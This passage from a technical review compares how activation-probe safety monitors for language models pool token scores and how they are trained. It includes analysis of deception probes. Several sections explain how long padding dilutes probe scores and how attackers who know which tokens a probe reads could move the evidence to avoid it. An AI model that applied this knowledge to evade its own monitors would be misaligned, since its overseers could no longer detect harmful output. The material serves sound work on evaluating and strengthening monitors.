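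The correlation between the probe and the models' words was weak under every reading tested, so the weakness is not specific to the final-position rule. With a second rating scale from 0 to 100, applied to four of the models, the highest correlation was 0.169 for the last prompt token, 0.080 for the average over the prompt, 0.135 for the last response token, and 0.163 for the average over the response.

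In Nemotron3-49B, however, the rule did matter for telling tests from real use. The final position worked in the first few layers but was close to chance in the middle and late ones. Averaging over the prompt in those layers gave an AUROC of about 0.3, so the scores separated the two kinds of prompt but ranked them in the wrong order. Multiplying the scores by -1 would raise the AUROC to about 0.7, but could make the scores wrong on another benchmark. Heidari and colleagues had set the threshold and its direction using two other benchmarks, and the direction that worked there was wrong for the honesty benchmark.

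### When the choice of tokens hardly matters

The best evidence that token choice may not matter much comes from probes for deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 of them on a model called Gemma 2 9B. The training texts were factual statements that followed a system prompt, an instruction at the start of the conversation, telling the model to be either honest or deceptive. The researchers varied the wording of the system prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens that the probe read, and calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained:

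| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

To see what 0.6% means, suppose AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.10 across the probes. The choice of tokens would then account for a standard deviation of about 0.008, and the system prompt for about 0.084. A team with limited time would be right to work on the system prompt first.

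The comparison did not include the final position on its own, though. The five options were the first five tokens of the response, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, and the template tokens. Natarajan and colleagues left out the last five tokens in their main experiments because they wanted the probe to detect the intent to deceive, not whether the statement was true. A statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal" becomes true or false only near its end, so a probe that reads the end of such a statement could learn to detect truth instead.

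The percentages also depend on how much each factor varied. The system prompts covered a broad range, including control pairs about jokes and role-play. A narrower set would probably have explained less of the variance, leaving a larger share for the tokens.

Even a token effect of exactly zero would not rule out reversals, because the analysis compares average performance. Suppose half the harmful texts in a test set have their evidence at the end and half at the beginning. One probe reads the end and the other the beginning:

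| Harmful texts tested | AUROC, reading the end | AUROC, reading the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence at the end | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Evidence at the beginning | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Both kinds equally | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The choice of tokens explains none of the variance in the overall AUROC, but it determines which half of the attacks the monitor catches. Each probe does slightly worse than guessing on the half it misses. If attackers learn which probe is in use and put the evidence at the beginning of 90% of their texts, the AUROC drops to 0.50 for the probe that reads the end and rises to 0.90 for the other.

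Averaging across training setups can similarly hide the effect of token choice. If reading early tokens helps with one system prompt and hurts equally with another, the average effect of token choice is zero, and the difference counts as an interaction between token choice and system prompt. Natarajan and colleagues report minor interactions between system prompts and sets of facts, but percentages for single factors cannot show whether token choice matters in particular combinations.

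Their results varied widely between datasets, even with the choice of tokens fixed, so an average can be misleading. The probe with the default system prompt had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets, but only 0.374 on one in which models faced pressure to lie about facts they knew. On that dataset, it tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than lies. A system prompt written for that kind of pressure raised the AUROC there to 0.697.

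## Windows, moving averages and learned weights

Several aggregation rules lie between the mean, which dilutes a short harmful passage, and the maximum, which rises as a text gets longer. They give extra weight to the most suspicious part of a text but are meant to keep a single token from determining the verdict. In the opening example, the harmful text H has five consecutive tokens that score 4 and 95 that score -1. The harmless text B has one stray token that scores 4.5 and 99 that score 0.5. The mean and the maximum both rank B as more dangerous.

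### Windows and moving averages

The opening example used a best window of five tokens. With a width of w tokens, the rule is

score = max over t of (sₜ + the next w - 1 scores) / w

A window of width 1 gives the maximum, and a window as long as the text gives the mean. With w = 10, the highest-scoring window in H contains the dangerous passage and five ordinary tokens, so it averages (5 × 4 - 5 × 1) / 10 = 1.5. The highest-scoring window in B averages (4.5 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.9, so H correctly ranks higher.

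An exponential moving average also smooths the scores, but older tokens fade gradually instead of dropping out of a window:

Eₜ = α × sₜ + (1 - α) × Eₜ₋₁

The text's score is the highest Eₜ. Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5. In H, the average is -1 when the dangerous passage begins, then rises to 1.5, 2.75, 3.38, 3.69 and 3.84. In B, the stray token raises it from 0.5 to 2.5, so this rule also correctly scores H above B. A smaller α gives earlier tokens more weight. With α at 0.05, the average peaks at 0.13 in H and 0.70 in B, so B again wrongly scores above H.

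The moving average is convenient for live monitoring because the monitor has to store only one number between tokens. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues switch to a moving average when they use their probe, although they average over 16-token windows when they train it.

### The width changes the answer

Nothing in the best-window rule determines w. Kramár and colleagues use 10 tokens by default, Cunningham and colleagues use 16, and McKenzie and colleagues use 40. On H and B, these three widths do not all give the same ranking:

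| Width | Best window in H | Best window in B | Which ranks as more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.50 | B |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.50 | H |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.90 | H |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.75 | B |
| 40 | -0.38 | 0.60 | B |
| 100 | -0.75 | 0.54 | B |

Widths from 2 to 13 rank the pair correctly, 14 gives a tie, and every other width gets it wrong.

Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem, in which a statistic computed from areas depends on where their boundaries are drawn. In the best-known demonstration, from 1979, Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor studied the share of Republican voters and the share of elderly people in Iowa. The correlation across the state's 99 counties was about 0.35. By merging the counties into larger districts in different ways, they could produce correlations from nearly -1 to nearly +1.

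The problem has two parts, unit size and boundary position, and both apply to text. Suppose a monitor cuts a text into separate blocks of five tokens. If H's dangerous passage fills one block exactly, that block averages 4. If a boundary splits the passage into three tokens and two, the block with three averages (3 × 4 - 2 × 1) / 5 = 2. With a threshold of 3, the verdict depends on where the first block starts. Sliding the window one token at a time solves the boundary problem, because some window will always line up with the passage, but the operator still has to choose the width.

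In a simple model, a harmful passage stands out most when the moving-average window is the same length as the passage. Suppose harmless token scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a harmful passage of m tokens scores h per token. The average of w harmless scores has a standard deviation of 1/√w. A window no longer than the passage can average h, which is h × √w standard deviations above 0. A longer window that covers the whole passage averages m × h / w, which is m × h / √w standard deviations above 0. A window eight times too long or too short, such as a 40-token window for a five-token passage, therefore reduces the separation by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

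An operator could run several widths at once and flag a text if any of them gives a high score, but each extra width adds another chance of a false alarm. Comparing monitors at several widths before choosing one avoids these extra false alarms. If the best monitor changes with the width, the benchmark does not establish which monitor is better.

### Weights that depend on the tokens

Softmax weighting avoids a fixed width by giving each token a weight that rises with its own score:

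weight of token t = exp(sₜ / φ) / (sum of exp(sᵢ / φ) over all tokens i)

The text's score is the weighted average of its token scores. The constant φ, called the temperature, acts much like the width of a window. A temperature near zero gives the maximum, and a very high one gives the mean. With φ = 1, H correctly ranks above B, scoring 3.43 to B's 1.92. With φ = 5, the value McKenzie and colleagues use, the order reverses, with H at -0.37 and B at 0.59. Only temperatures between about 0.6 and 2.1 rank this pair correctly, but the useful range depends on the scale of a probe's scores, so 5 may suit theirs.

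Softmax weighting delays dilution but does not prevent it. In H, a dangerous token scores 5 points more than an ordinary one, so with φ = 1 it gets as much weight as about 148 ordinary tokens (exp(5)). The five dangerous tokens together get half the weight in a text with 742 ordinary tokens, but less than 0.1% in a text with 900,000.

An attention probe learns two sets of weights, one to decide how relevant a token is and one to decide what it says about danger. If q and v are these sets and xₜ stands for the activations at token t, then

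score = sum over t of aₜ × (v·xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / (sum of exp(q·xᵢ) over all tokens i)

Suppose the probe has learned to give the dangerous tokens in H a relevance of 3 and every other token, including the stray one in B, a relevance of 0. Each dangerous token then gets about 20 times the weight of an ordinary one, and H scores 1.57. B's tokens are all weighted equally, so its score remains the plain mean of 0.54.

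The probe can still fail on texts much longer than those it trained on. Five tokens among 1,000 hold half the weight only if their relevance exceeds that of the others by about 5.3. Among 900,000 tokens, the gap must be about 12.1. Training on short texts does little to produce a gap that large.

Kramár and colleagues therefore tried a separate maximum for each attention head, a design they call MultiMax. A head is one set of weights v, and a probe may have ten or twenty:

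score = (max over t of v₁·xₜ) + (max over t of v₂·xₜ) + …

Padding cannot dilute this score, but the heads may select unrelated tokens. Suppose one head responds to talk of attacks and another to requests for working code. In a harmful prompt, a single token scores 3 on both heads, for a total of 6. In a long harmless prompt, one token scores 3.5 on the first head and another, half a million tokens later, scores 3 on the second. The total is 6.5, so the harmless prompt ranks as more dangerous.

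Their last design computes an attention-weighted average inside each ten-token window and keeps the highest average. Text outside a window does not reduce the weights of the tokens inside it. With the relevance values above, the best window in H scores 3.76, compared with 1.5 for a plain average over ten tokens. Even a 40-token window would score 2.71, compared with -0.38 for a plain average, so the choice of width matters less with learned weights.

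### Google DeepMind's comparison

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested all of these rules except softmax weighting and the plain best window, using probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had 3,175 prompts, none of them long. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and each combined a short request, harmless or harmful, with large amounts of program code.

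Four of the nine test sets contained harmless prompts: short and long ordinary requests, and short and multi-turn discussions of security. The other five contained attacks: short, long and multi-turn ones, known jailbreaks, and attacks from automated testing. For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation data. They chose the threshold on the same data, which contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. The long tests therefore measure how well a threshold chosen on short texts works on long ones.

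| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Moving average of linear scores | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
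| Attention in training, maximum per head in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| Maximum per head | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Maximum per head, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Windowed attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Windowed attention in training, maximum per head in use | 8.12% | 1.73% | 0.5% | 1.85% | 2.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

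The miss rates of these probes lie within eight percentage points of each other on short attacks but range from 0 to 99% on long ones. The attention probe misses almost as many long attacks as the mean probe, which is consistent with the arithmetic of relevance gaps. Kramár and colleagues write that softmax weighting makes the attention probe flag too many long texts, but in their table it flags no long ordinary prompts and misses most long attacks. Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but took 22 times as much compute.

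The 20-head maximum catches every long attack but also flags 82% of long ordinary prompts, so it is useless at that length. Having more heads probably contributed. If each head's maximum rises by the same amount as texts get longer, the total rises in proportion to the number of heads. If the heads are also independent, the total's random spread grows only with the square root of that number, so a threshold set on short texts fails sooner with more heads. However, the probes that take a maximum per head also varied widely between random starting points, so one pair of results cannot isolate the effect of the extra heads.

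Kramár and colleagues selected windowed attention for their further experiments. All but one of the miss rates for long attacks in the table fit multiples of 1/231, so the test set may have had 231 long attacks. If so, windowed attention's 3.03% miss rate means it missed seven, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%.

The ranking of the best probes is also uncertain. When the researchers resampled their 100 training runs, windowed attention beat the mean probe every time, but it beat a probe design found by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's automated program search, only 51% of the time. The AlphaEvolve design had a weighted error of 2.53%. The search had selected it partly for its performance on long prompts.

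### One table, two winners

The mean and the moving average swap places depending on how one summarises the nine tests. Both use simple linear token scores, so the comparison is mainly about aggregation:

| Test set | Mean | Moving average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 1.05% | 1.01% | 50 |
| Long ordinary prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.55% | 50 |
| Short security questions flagged | 11.41% | 16.78% | 2 |
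| Multi-turn security discussions flagged | 8.20% | 75.41% | 2 |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 11.37% | 2 |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 1.73% | 2 |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.32% | 5.41% | 2 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.95% | 2 |
| Attacks from automated testing missed | 47.56% | 14.15% | 2 |
| Weighted error | 6.18% | 8.63% | |
| Plain average | 35.0% | 15.8% | |

The mean probe has a lower weighted error than the moving-average probe, but the moving-average probe does much better on a plain average of the nine rates, a figure Kramár and colleagues do not report. The results differ because the researchers penalise false alarms on ordinary prompts heavily, since attacks are rare in real traffic. More than two thirds of the moving-average probe's weighted error comes from long ordinary prompts. The plain average is a little unfair to both probes because their thresholds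 were tuned for the weighted error.

The paper's formula gives misses a weight of 5, but the printed errors fit a weight of 2, as shown in the table. (In the paper's alternative results, the stated weight is 1 and the errors fit 0.4.) With a weight of 5 and the same thresholds, the error would be 12.3% for the mean and 8.5% for the moving average, which reverses the paper's ranking. The order changes at a weight of about 3.1.

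Neither probe is good enough to use alone. An operator has reason to prefer the mean if the main concern is wrongly refusing ordinary customers, and the moving average if the main concern is missing attacks.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade uses a probe for easy cases and a language model for the rest. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, there are two thresholds:

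- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the prompt passes.
- If it is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt.
- If it lies in between, the language model decides.

The search for good thresholds starts with a cascade that sends every prompt to the language model, then gradually reassigns prompts to the probe from both ends of the probe's score range. Each step takes prompts from whichever end adds less error per language-model call avoided. The error can fall during this process because the probe is sometimes right when the language model is wrong.

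The best combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost of sending every prompt to Flash. Kramár and colleagues report in one place that 8% of prompts reached Flash and in another that about 3% did. They drew their cost curves by trying thresholds on the test data, which probably makes the combination look slightly better than it is, and the error bars overlap at most points.

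McKenzie and colleagues define uncertainty differently, as closeness to the median score. Their cascade sends the texts nearest the median to a language model, then averages its score with the probe's. This beat either method alone across a range of budgets, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. But half the texts in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between the classes. In traffic with 100 dangerous texts per million, almost all the texts around the median would be harmless, and the cascade would mostly use the language model on texts that don't need a second score.

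Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by escalating every exchange whose score exceeds a single threshold. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the second classifier 0.45. The system uses about one fortieth of the compute of their previous single classifier, which read every exchange. Combining the probe with the second classifier also improves accuracy, apparently because their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate language-model classifiers.

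The first stage's aggregation rule still matters because the language model never receives texts that the probe clears. If padding pushes 90% of long attacks below the lower threshold, the system misses at least 90% of them, even with a perfect second stage. False alarms matter less at this stage because they use extra compute but do not by themselves cause refusals.

Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash checked every prompt that either of the two linear probes flagged, and its errors were independent of theirs. A cascade starting with the moving-average probe would miss 7.7% of long attacks and flag about 0.1% of long ordinary prompts, while one starting with the mean probe would miss 99.2% of the attacks. The moving-average probe is therefore a much better first stage for long prompts, despite its worse weighted error. However, Flash would have to read about 14% of the long ordinary prompts, and reading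 hundreds of thousands of tokens is expensive.

### Other comparisons of pooling rules

Whether the monitor scores a finished response or one still in progress can decide which rule looks best. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested four probes on responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first column of results below is for complete responses. In the live test, the alarm went off at the first score above a threshold, which they set using the highest score in each of a set of safe responses:

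| Probe | AUROC, complete response | Harmful responses caught live | Safe responses flagged live | Typical position of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29% of the way through |
| Last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 14.5% | 26% |
| Best window | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Attention | 0.965 | 82.4% | 4.7% | 15% |

The mean ranks complete responses best, but in live use the best window catches slightly more harmful responses, and earlier, with about a fifth of the false alarms. An operator who chose between the two by AUROC on complete responses would pick the mean, which is the worse live monitor. Thresholds also carried over poorly to new data. When Guan and colleagues aimed for a 5% false-alarm rate on complete responses, the actual rate was 19.0% for the mean probe and 12.2% for the window.

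Text length matters in other studies too. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained a probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so that one suspicious term in a harmless discussion would not decide the outcome. This probe outperformed the others on exchanges about biological and chemical weapons, which averaged about 3,000 tokens. On general high-stakes texts of about 300 tokens, it trailed the best probe by up to 1.4 percentage points on a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-alarm rates. The two datasets also differed in topic and in how carefully experts had defined harm, so length may not fully explain the difference.

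Averaging the eight highest-scoring windows protects less against a stray token than it seems to, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. A single stray token appears in 16 windows, so all eight windows in the average can contain it. In B, all eight contain it and average 0.75, the same as the single highest-scoring window. A high average would require separate evidence only if the windows could not overlap. He and colleagues also add a training penalty for uneven scores in harmless exchanges, which may help more directly. On the chemical tests with a Llama model, the eight-window average alone raised the score from 78.9% with Anthropic's training method to 81.0%, but the new method's results had a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

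In the same tests, Google DeepMind's windowed attention scored 70.1% with the Llama model and came behind both other methods on all three models. Kramár and colleagues themselves found that plain attention did slightly better than windowed attention on short public datasets, with a median AUROC of 0.983 against 0.979. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from attention, softmax weighting and the mean, all of which use every token. The windowed design suits short harmful requests in very long prompts, but there is no reason to expect it to outperform other methods where evidence is spread across a short conversation.

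Learned weights are often a sensible compromise when the operator does not know where the evidence will be. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the attention probe reached an AUROC of 0.755 on high-stakes conversations, close to the 0.774 of the best mean probe. On sycophancy, the mean probes ranked last and the attention probe ranked near the top. In one example, it put 38% of its weight on the single token that repeated the user's false answer.

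In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) report larger gains from learning the weights. They tested probes for toxic prompts on a small Llama model, using F1, the measure the Qwen team used for Qwen3Guard. Fixed pooling scored 73.5 out of 100, a simple learned weighting 80.5, and a more elaborate attention mechanism 84.5. The order was the same on two other models. When the probes were trained on a different dataset, the scores fell to 53.3, 64.8 and 72.9, and the gap between fixed pooling and both learned methods widened.

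These probes also combine information across the model's layers, and the most elaborate one has 35 million trainable parameters, compared with about 3,000 for fixed pooling. Some of the gain may come from that extra capacity rather than from how the probes choose tokens. To separate the two effects, Meyoyan and Del Corro would have to give the fixed-pooling probe a similarly large network to process each token before pooling.

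## Training a token-level probe on prompt-level labels

A live monitor needs a score for every token, but most public safety datasets label only whole responses as harmful or harmless, as Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADTGuard*. Labelling tokens by hand is too expensive at scale. Copying a response's label to all of its tokens avoids this expense, but it marks the harmless opening of a harmful response as harmful. Many researchers instead use an aggregation rule to combine the token scores into a prompt-level score, and adjust the probe's weights until the prompt-level scores agree with the labels. The trained probe scores every token, although its training data had no token-level labels.

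### What the labels leave open

Training requires only that harmful texts get higher prompt-level scores than harmless ones, and many different sets of token scores meet that requirement. The token scores therefore may not show where the harm is in a text. Using them to locate it is an ecological inference, because it draws a conclusion about single tokens from a pattern among whole texts.

Suppose every harmful training text has 100 tokens, including a five-token dangerous passage and five harmless one-token technical terms elsewhere. No harmless training text contains either. A "danger probe" scores the dangerous tokens 1 and all others 0, and a "jargon probe" does the same for the technical terms. Both probes give every harmful text a mean score of 0.05 and a maximum of 1, and every harmless text a mean and maximum of 0. They therefore have the same training error and a prompt-level AUROC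 of 1, whether token scores are aggregated by mean or maximum. Within a harmful text, however, the danger probe has a token-level AUROC of 1, while the jargon probe's is 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

Adding harmless texts with technical terms to the training set would separate the two probes, because the jargon probe would score those texts as high as the harmful ones. Adding more texts of the kind already there would not separate them. So what a probe learns about tokens depends on which harmless texts the training set contains.

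### One harmful part is enough

Dietterich and colleagues studied this kind of training in 1997 and named it multiple-instance learning. They wanted to predict whether a molecule would bind to a target. A molecule can take many shapes and binds if at least one of them fits, but the experiment shows only whether it binds, not which shape fits. They called the molecule a bag and its shapes instances. For a monitor, the text is the bag and its tokens are the instances. The standard assumption is that a text is harmful if any part of it is.

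Under this assumption, a harmless label gives far more information about the tokens than a harmful one. A harmless label means that every token in the text is harmless, but a harmful label on a 100-token text rules out only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label its tokens, the one in which they are all harmless.

The assumption can also fail. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, argues that harm often depends on combinations of words and their context, so a single token may have no stable label. For example, someone might quote a threat they received and ask how to report it. The whole text is harmless, although the same threat would be harmful elsewhere. If the question comes first, a probe can use it as context when scoring the threat, because a token's activations reflect the tokens before it. If the threat comes first, the probe scores it without that context.

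### Which tokens the training changes

Training lowers a loss, which measures how far the scores are from the labels. At each step it computes a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each token score rose slightly. With a single loss on the prompt-level score S, the aggregation rule determines how the gradient is divided among the tokens. A token's share is the amount by which S rises for each point added to that token's score:

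- Mean: 1/n for every token
- Maximum: 1 for the highest-scoring token and 0 for the rest
- Softmax weighting: aₜ × (1 + (sₜ - S) / φ), where aₜ is the token's weight and φ the temperature

In H, the harmful text from the opening example, five dangerous tokens score 4 and 95 ordinary tokens score -1. With φ = 1, the shares are:

| Rule | Each dangerous token | Each ordinary token | All dangerous tokens |
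|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | 1 for one of them, 0 for the others | 0 | 1 |
| Softmax weighting | 0.278 | -0.004 | 1.39 |

Because H is harmful, training pushes its score up. Under the mean, 95% of that push goes to harmless tokens. Under softmax weighting, the harmless tokens have negative shares of the push, because raising one of their scores would shift weight away from the dangerous tokens and lower the text's score. Training therefore raises the dangerous tokens' scores and lowers the harmless tokens' scores, even though no token has a label.

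The maximum rule helps only if the probe already gives the dangerous tokens the highest scores. If the scores are random at the start of training, the highest-scoring token in H is an ordinary one 95% of the time. The rule then raises the scores of that token and others like it, which makes the mistake more likely to recur. Harmless texts correct the mistake if they contain similar tokens, because the rule lowers those tokens' scores there.

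Cunningham and colleagues tried training their probe with a running maximum, and note that the gradient reaches only the highest-scoring position, which can make training difficult. They also tried moving gradually from ordinary token scores to the running maximum. Both methods did worse than the softmax-weighted loss they adopted. Softmax weights can also concentrate the gradient on a few tokens, though to a lesser degree, because tokens that score high by chance dominate early training. *SingProbe Technical Report* therefore starts with equal weights and gives high-scoring tokens more weight only once the scores differ enough.

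### The loss in Constitutional Classifiers++

The loss that Cunningham and colleagues chose first averages the token scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. Let zₜ be the average for the window that ends at token t. Each window then makes its own prediction of the label for the whole exchange, meaning the user's message and the response together:

loss = sum over t of wₜ × ℓ(zₜ), where wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / (sum of exp(zᵢ / τ) over all windows i)

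Here ℓ is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(-zₜ)) for a harmful exchange and log(1 + exp(zₜ)) for a harmless one. The temperature τ is 1. These weights multiply the windows' losses, whereas the softmax weights above multiply their scores.

Cunningham and colleagues justify the weights with two exchanges that start with the same harmless passage. One later becomes harmful and the other does not. With equal weights, the two labels pull the scores for the shared opening in opposite directions, and the probe settles on a 50% probability of harm there. With softmax weights, the probe can give the opening a low score in both exchanges at little cost. The effect is large, as three invented exchanges of 110 windows show:

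| Exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, 100 opening windows at -3 and 10 later ones at 3 | 2.78 | 0.12 |
| Harmful, all windows at -3 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Harmless, one window at 3 and 109 at -3 | 0.08 | 2.41 |

In the first row, the probe correctly locates the harm, and softmax weights almost eliminate its penalty. In the second, the probe misses the harm and receives the full penalty. In the third, the penalty for a single false alarm is about 32 times as large as it would be with equal weights. This larger penalty suits a live monitor, where one high score can stop the whole response.

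This loss allows a probe to locate the harm but does not require it to. If all 110 windows in the first exchange scored 3, the loss would be 0.05, lower than for the correct answer. Scoring the opening this high raises the loss only on harmless exchanges with similar openings. If the training set has none, the probe can learn to treat a typical opening as harmful.

The ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, used about 7,000 exchanges in which testers tried to get information about weapons from a model. Cunningham and colleagues set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The probe with neither smoothing nor softmax weights let through the largest number of harmful answers. Adding either one improved the probe, and using both worked best. With both, and with activations from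 every layer, about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded. Smoothing windows of about 16 tokens worked best.

These results show that the loss helps catch harmful exchanges, but not that high-scoring tokens are the harmful ones. The test counted an attempt as blocked if the probe raised an alarm at any point, even on a harmless opening.

### Labels that can test location

To test whether a probe shows where harm occurs in a text, researchers need labels for parts of the text, and those labels must match the claim being tested. Testing whether a monitor stops a response in time requires knowing where the response first becomes harmful. Testing whether the highest-scoring tokens are the harmful ones requires labels for individual words or passages. A good score should stay high after the harm begins for the first purpose, but fall again when the harmful passage ends for the second.

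*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) compares three ways to produce word-level labels for FineHarm, a dataset of harmful responses:

- Mark a token as harmful if its probability differs by a wide margin between a safety-trained model and an uncensored one.
- Ask a language model to make the response harmless by deleting words, and mark the deleted words.
- Mark all the content words, such as nouns and verbs, and leave out function words such as "the".

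The third method performed best, so the researchers applied it to sentences that a language model had judged harmful. But marking every noun in a harmful sentence is a crude way to locate harm, and *SingProbe Technical Report* found substantial noise in the labels on manual inspection. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, use a stricter method for prompts. They ask a language model which words make a prompt safe and, separately, which make it unsafe, so one of the two questions has a false premise. If the model rejects the false premise and accepts the true one, they keep the words that appear in both answers. Otherwise they create no word labels for that prompt. In a human evaluation, the labels agreed well with people's judgments.

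Ant Group built SingStreamBench to study the onset of harm in responses. After each sentence, a language model classifies the response so far as safe or unsafe, and the first sentence that makes it unsafe marks the onset. People checked the 210 examples in the core version, and a larger version has 2,428. The benchmark includes safe refusals of harmful questions and safe openings that continue safely. These controls matter because harmful responses in most existing datasets become harmful almost immediately, so a probe that reacts only to the question can seem to detect the onset.

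Ant Group then trained four probes on the same data and the same model, changing only the training method. The AUROCs below are averages over FineHarm and both versions of SingStreamBench, and the response-level figures use the highest token score:

| Training method | Response-level AUROC | Token-level AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.988 | 0.948 |
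| Kelp | 0.991 | 0.919 |
| SingProbe | 0.989 | 0.948 |

The ranking reverses for Kelp, the streaming monitor mentioned earlier, which is best at ranking whole responses and worst at ranking tokens. An operator who chose a probe by its response-level result would get the weakest one for finding where harm begins. The reversal depends on Ant Group's own reproduction of Kelp. On FineHarm alone, Kelp ranked tokens slightly better than equal weights did. The table also shows that the Constitutional Classifiers++ loss improved the token-level figure as well as the response-level one, evidence missing from the Anthropic ablation.

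Even a token-level AUROC can be high for a probe that can't tell which tokens within a response are harmful. Suppose a fifth of all harmless tokens are in the openings of harmful responses. A probe that scores every token in a harmful response 1 and every token in a harmless response 0 has an AUROC of 0.9 when all the tokens are pooled. Ant Group appears to have pooled tokens this way to calculate its figures. Comparing tokens only within the same harmful response would give the probe an AUROC of 0.5, because it scores all of them the same.

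Adding a few token labels to the training data may be a reasonable compromise. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) warns that a monitor trained only on the final token's label may classify finished responses accurately but fail to detect harm early. The paper adds labels at random positions in each response, using a second model to find where the harm begins in unsafe ones. Together, the added labels have the same weight in the loss as the label for the finished response.

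Wei and colleagues try to avoid using a second model. After each pass through the training data, they treat every rise in the probe's score during a harmful response as a possible start of the harm. If the score rose by 0.1 at token 20 and by 0.3 at token 60, the estimated chance that harm has begun is 25% from token 20 and 100% from token 60. These estimates gradually replace the copied labels as training targets. The method can improve a good initial estimate, but it could also reinforce a bad one. Because the new labels come from the probe's own scores, they can't be used to check whether those scores are right.

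*NExT-Guard* argues, more optimistically, that monitors trained on whole responses already contain token-level risk signals, and that training on token labels is expensive and leads to overfitting. Its strong benchmark results support the claim that such monitors can work during generation, but not that they flag the right tokens.

### False alarms from technical words

In practice, He and colleagues found a counterpart to the jargon probe in streaming probes, which raise false alarms when harmless conversations contain terms associated with biological or chemical weapons. In one example, a user asked for believable disease names for a science-fiction novel and suggested "Neo-Ebola". The Anthropic training data already included many harmless technical conversations, so He and colleagues blame the aggregation rule as well as the data. They argue that softmax weights and maxima let a few high-scoring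 tokens determine the verdict.

Their probe pools the eight highest-scoring windows, so each of those windows gets an eighth of the gradient and the others get none. Their variance penalty discourages uneven window scores and gives the most weight to suspicious windows. They apply it only to harmless exchanges, because a harmful one may have real evidence in several separate places. Applying it to all exchanges reduced performance on the chemical tests.

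On the biological tests, He and colleagues report these results on the logarithmic-scale AUROC:

| Training method | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++ loss | 65.35% | 60.87% | 70.53% |
| Same, with variance penalty | 68.99% | 63.20% | 72.81% |
| Top eight windows | 78.83% | 77.72% | 82.87% |
| Top eight windows, with variance penalty | 82.15% | 80.47% | 84.62% |

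The top-eight rule accounts for most of the gain. This is somewhat surprising, given how much neighbouring windows overlap.

He and colleagues also report that their method raises the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate "by 35.55%", but do not make clear whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. From a starting point of 50%, a relative increase would give a detection rate of about 68%, and a percentage-point increase would give about 86%. The figure is probably in percentage points, because the paper pairs it with a 16.80% gain in logarithmic-scale AUROC, which is the difference between 82.15% and 65.35% for Llama. As a relative increase, that gain would be 25.7%. The detection rates appear only in a chart, so the text is not enough to settle the question.

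As the diagnosis predicts, the method helped most when the harmless and harmful examples were both about biology. The biological results average this test set with one whose harmless examples are everyday conversations. On the set with everyday conversations, the method improved Qwen's score from 86.66% to 94.07%. On the all-biology set, the averages imply a rise from about 35% to 66.88%. Gemma's score rose by about 1 percentage point on the set with everyday conversations and about 27 on the all-biology set.

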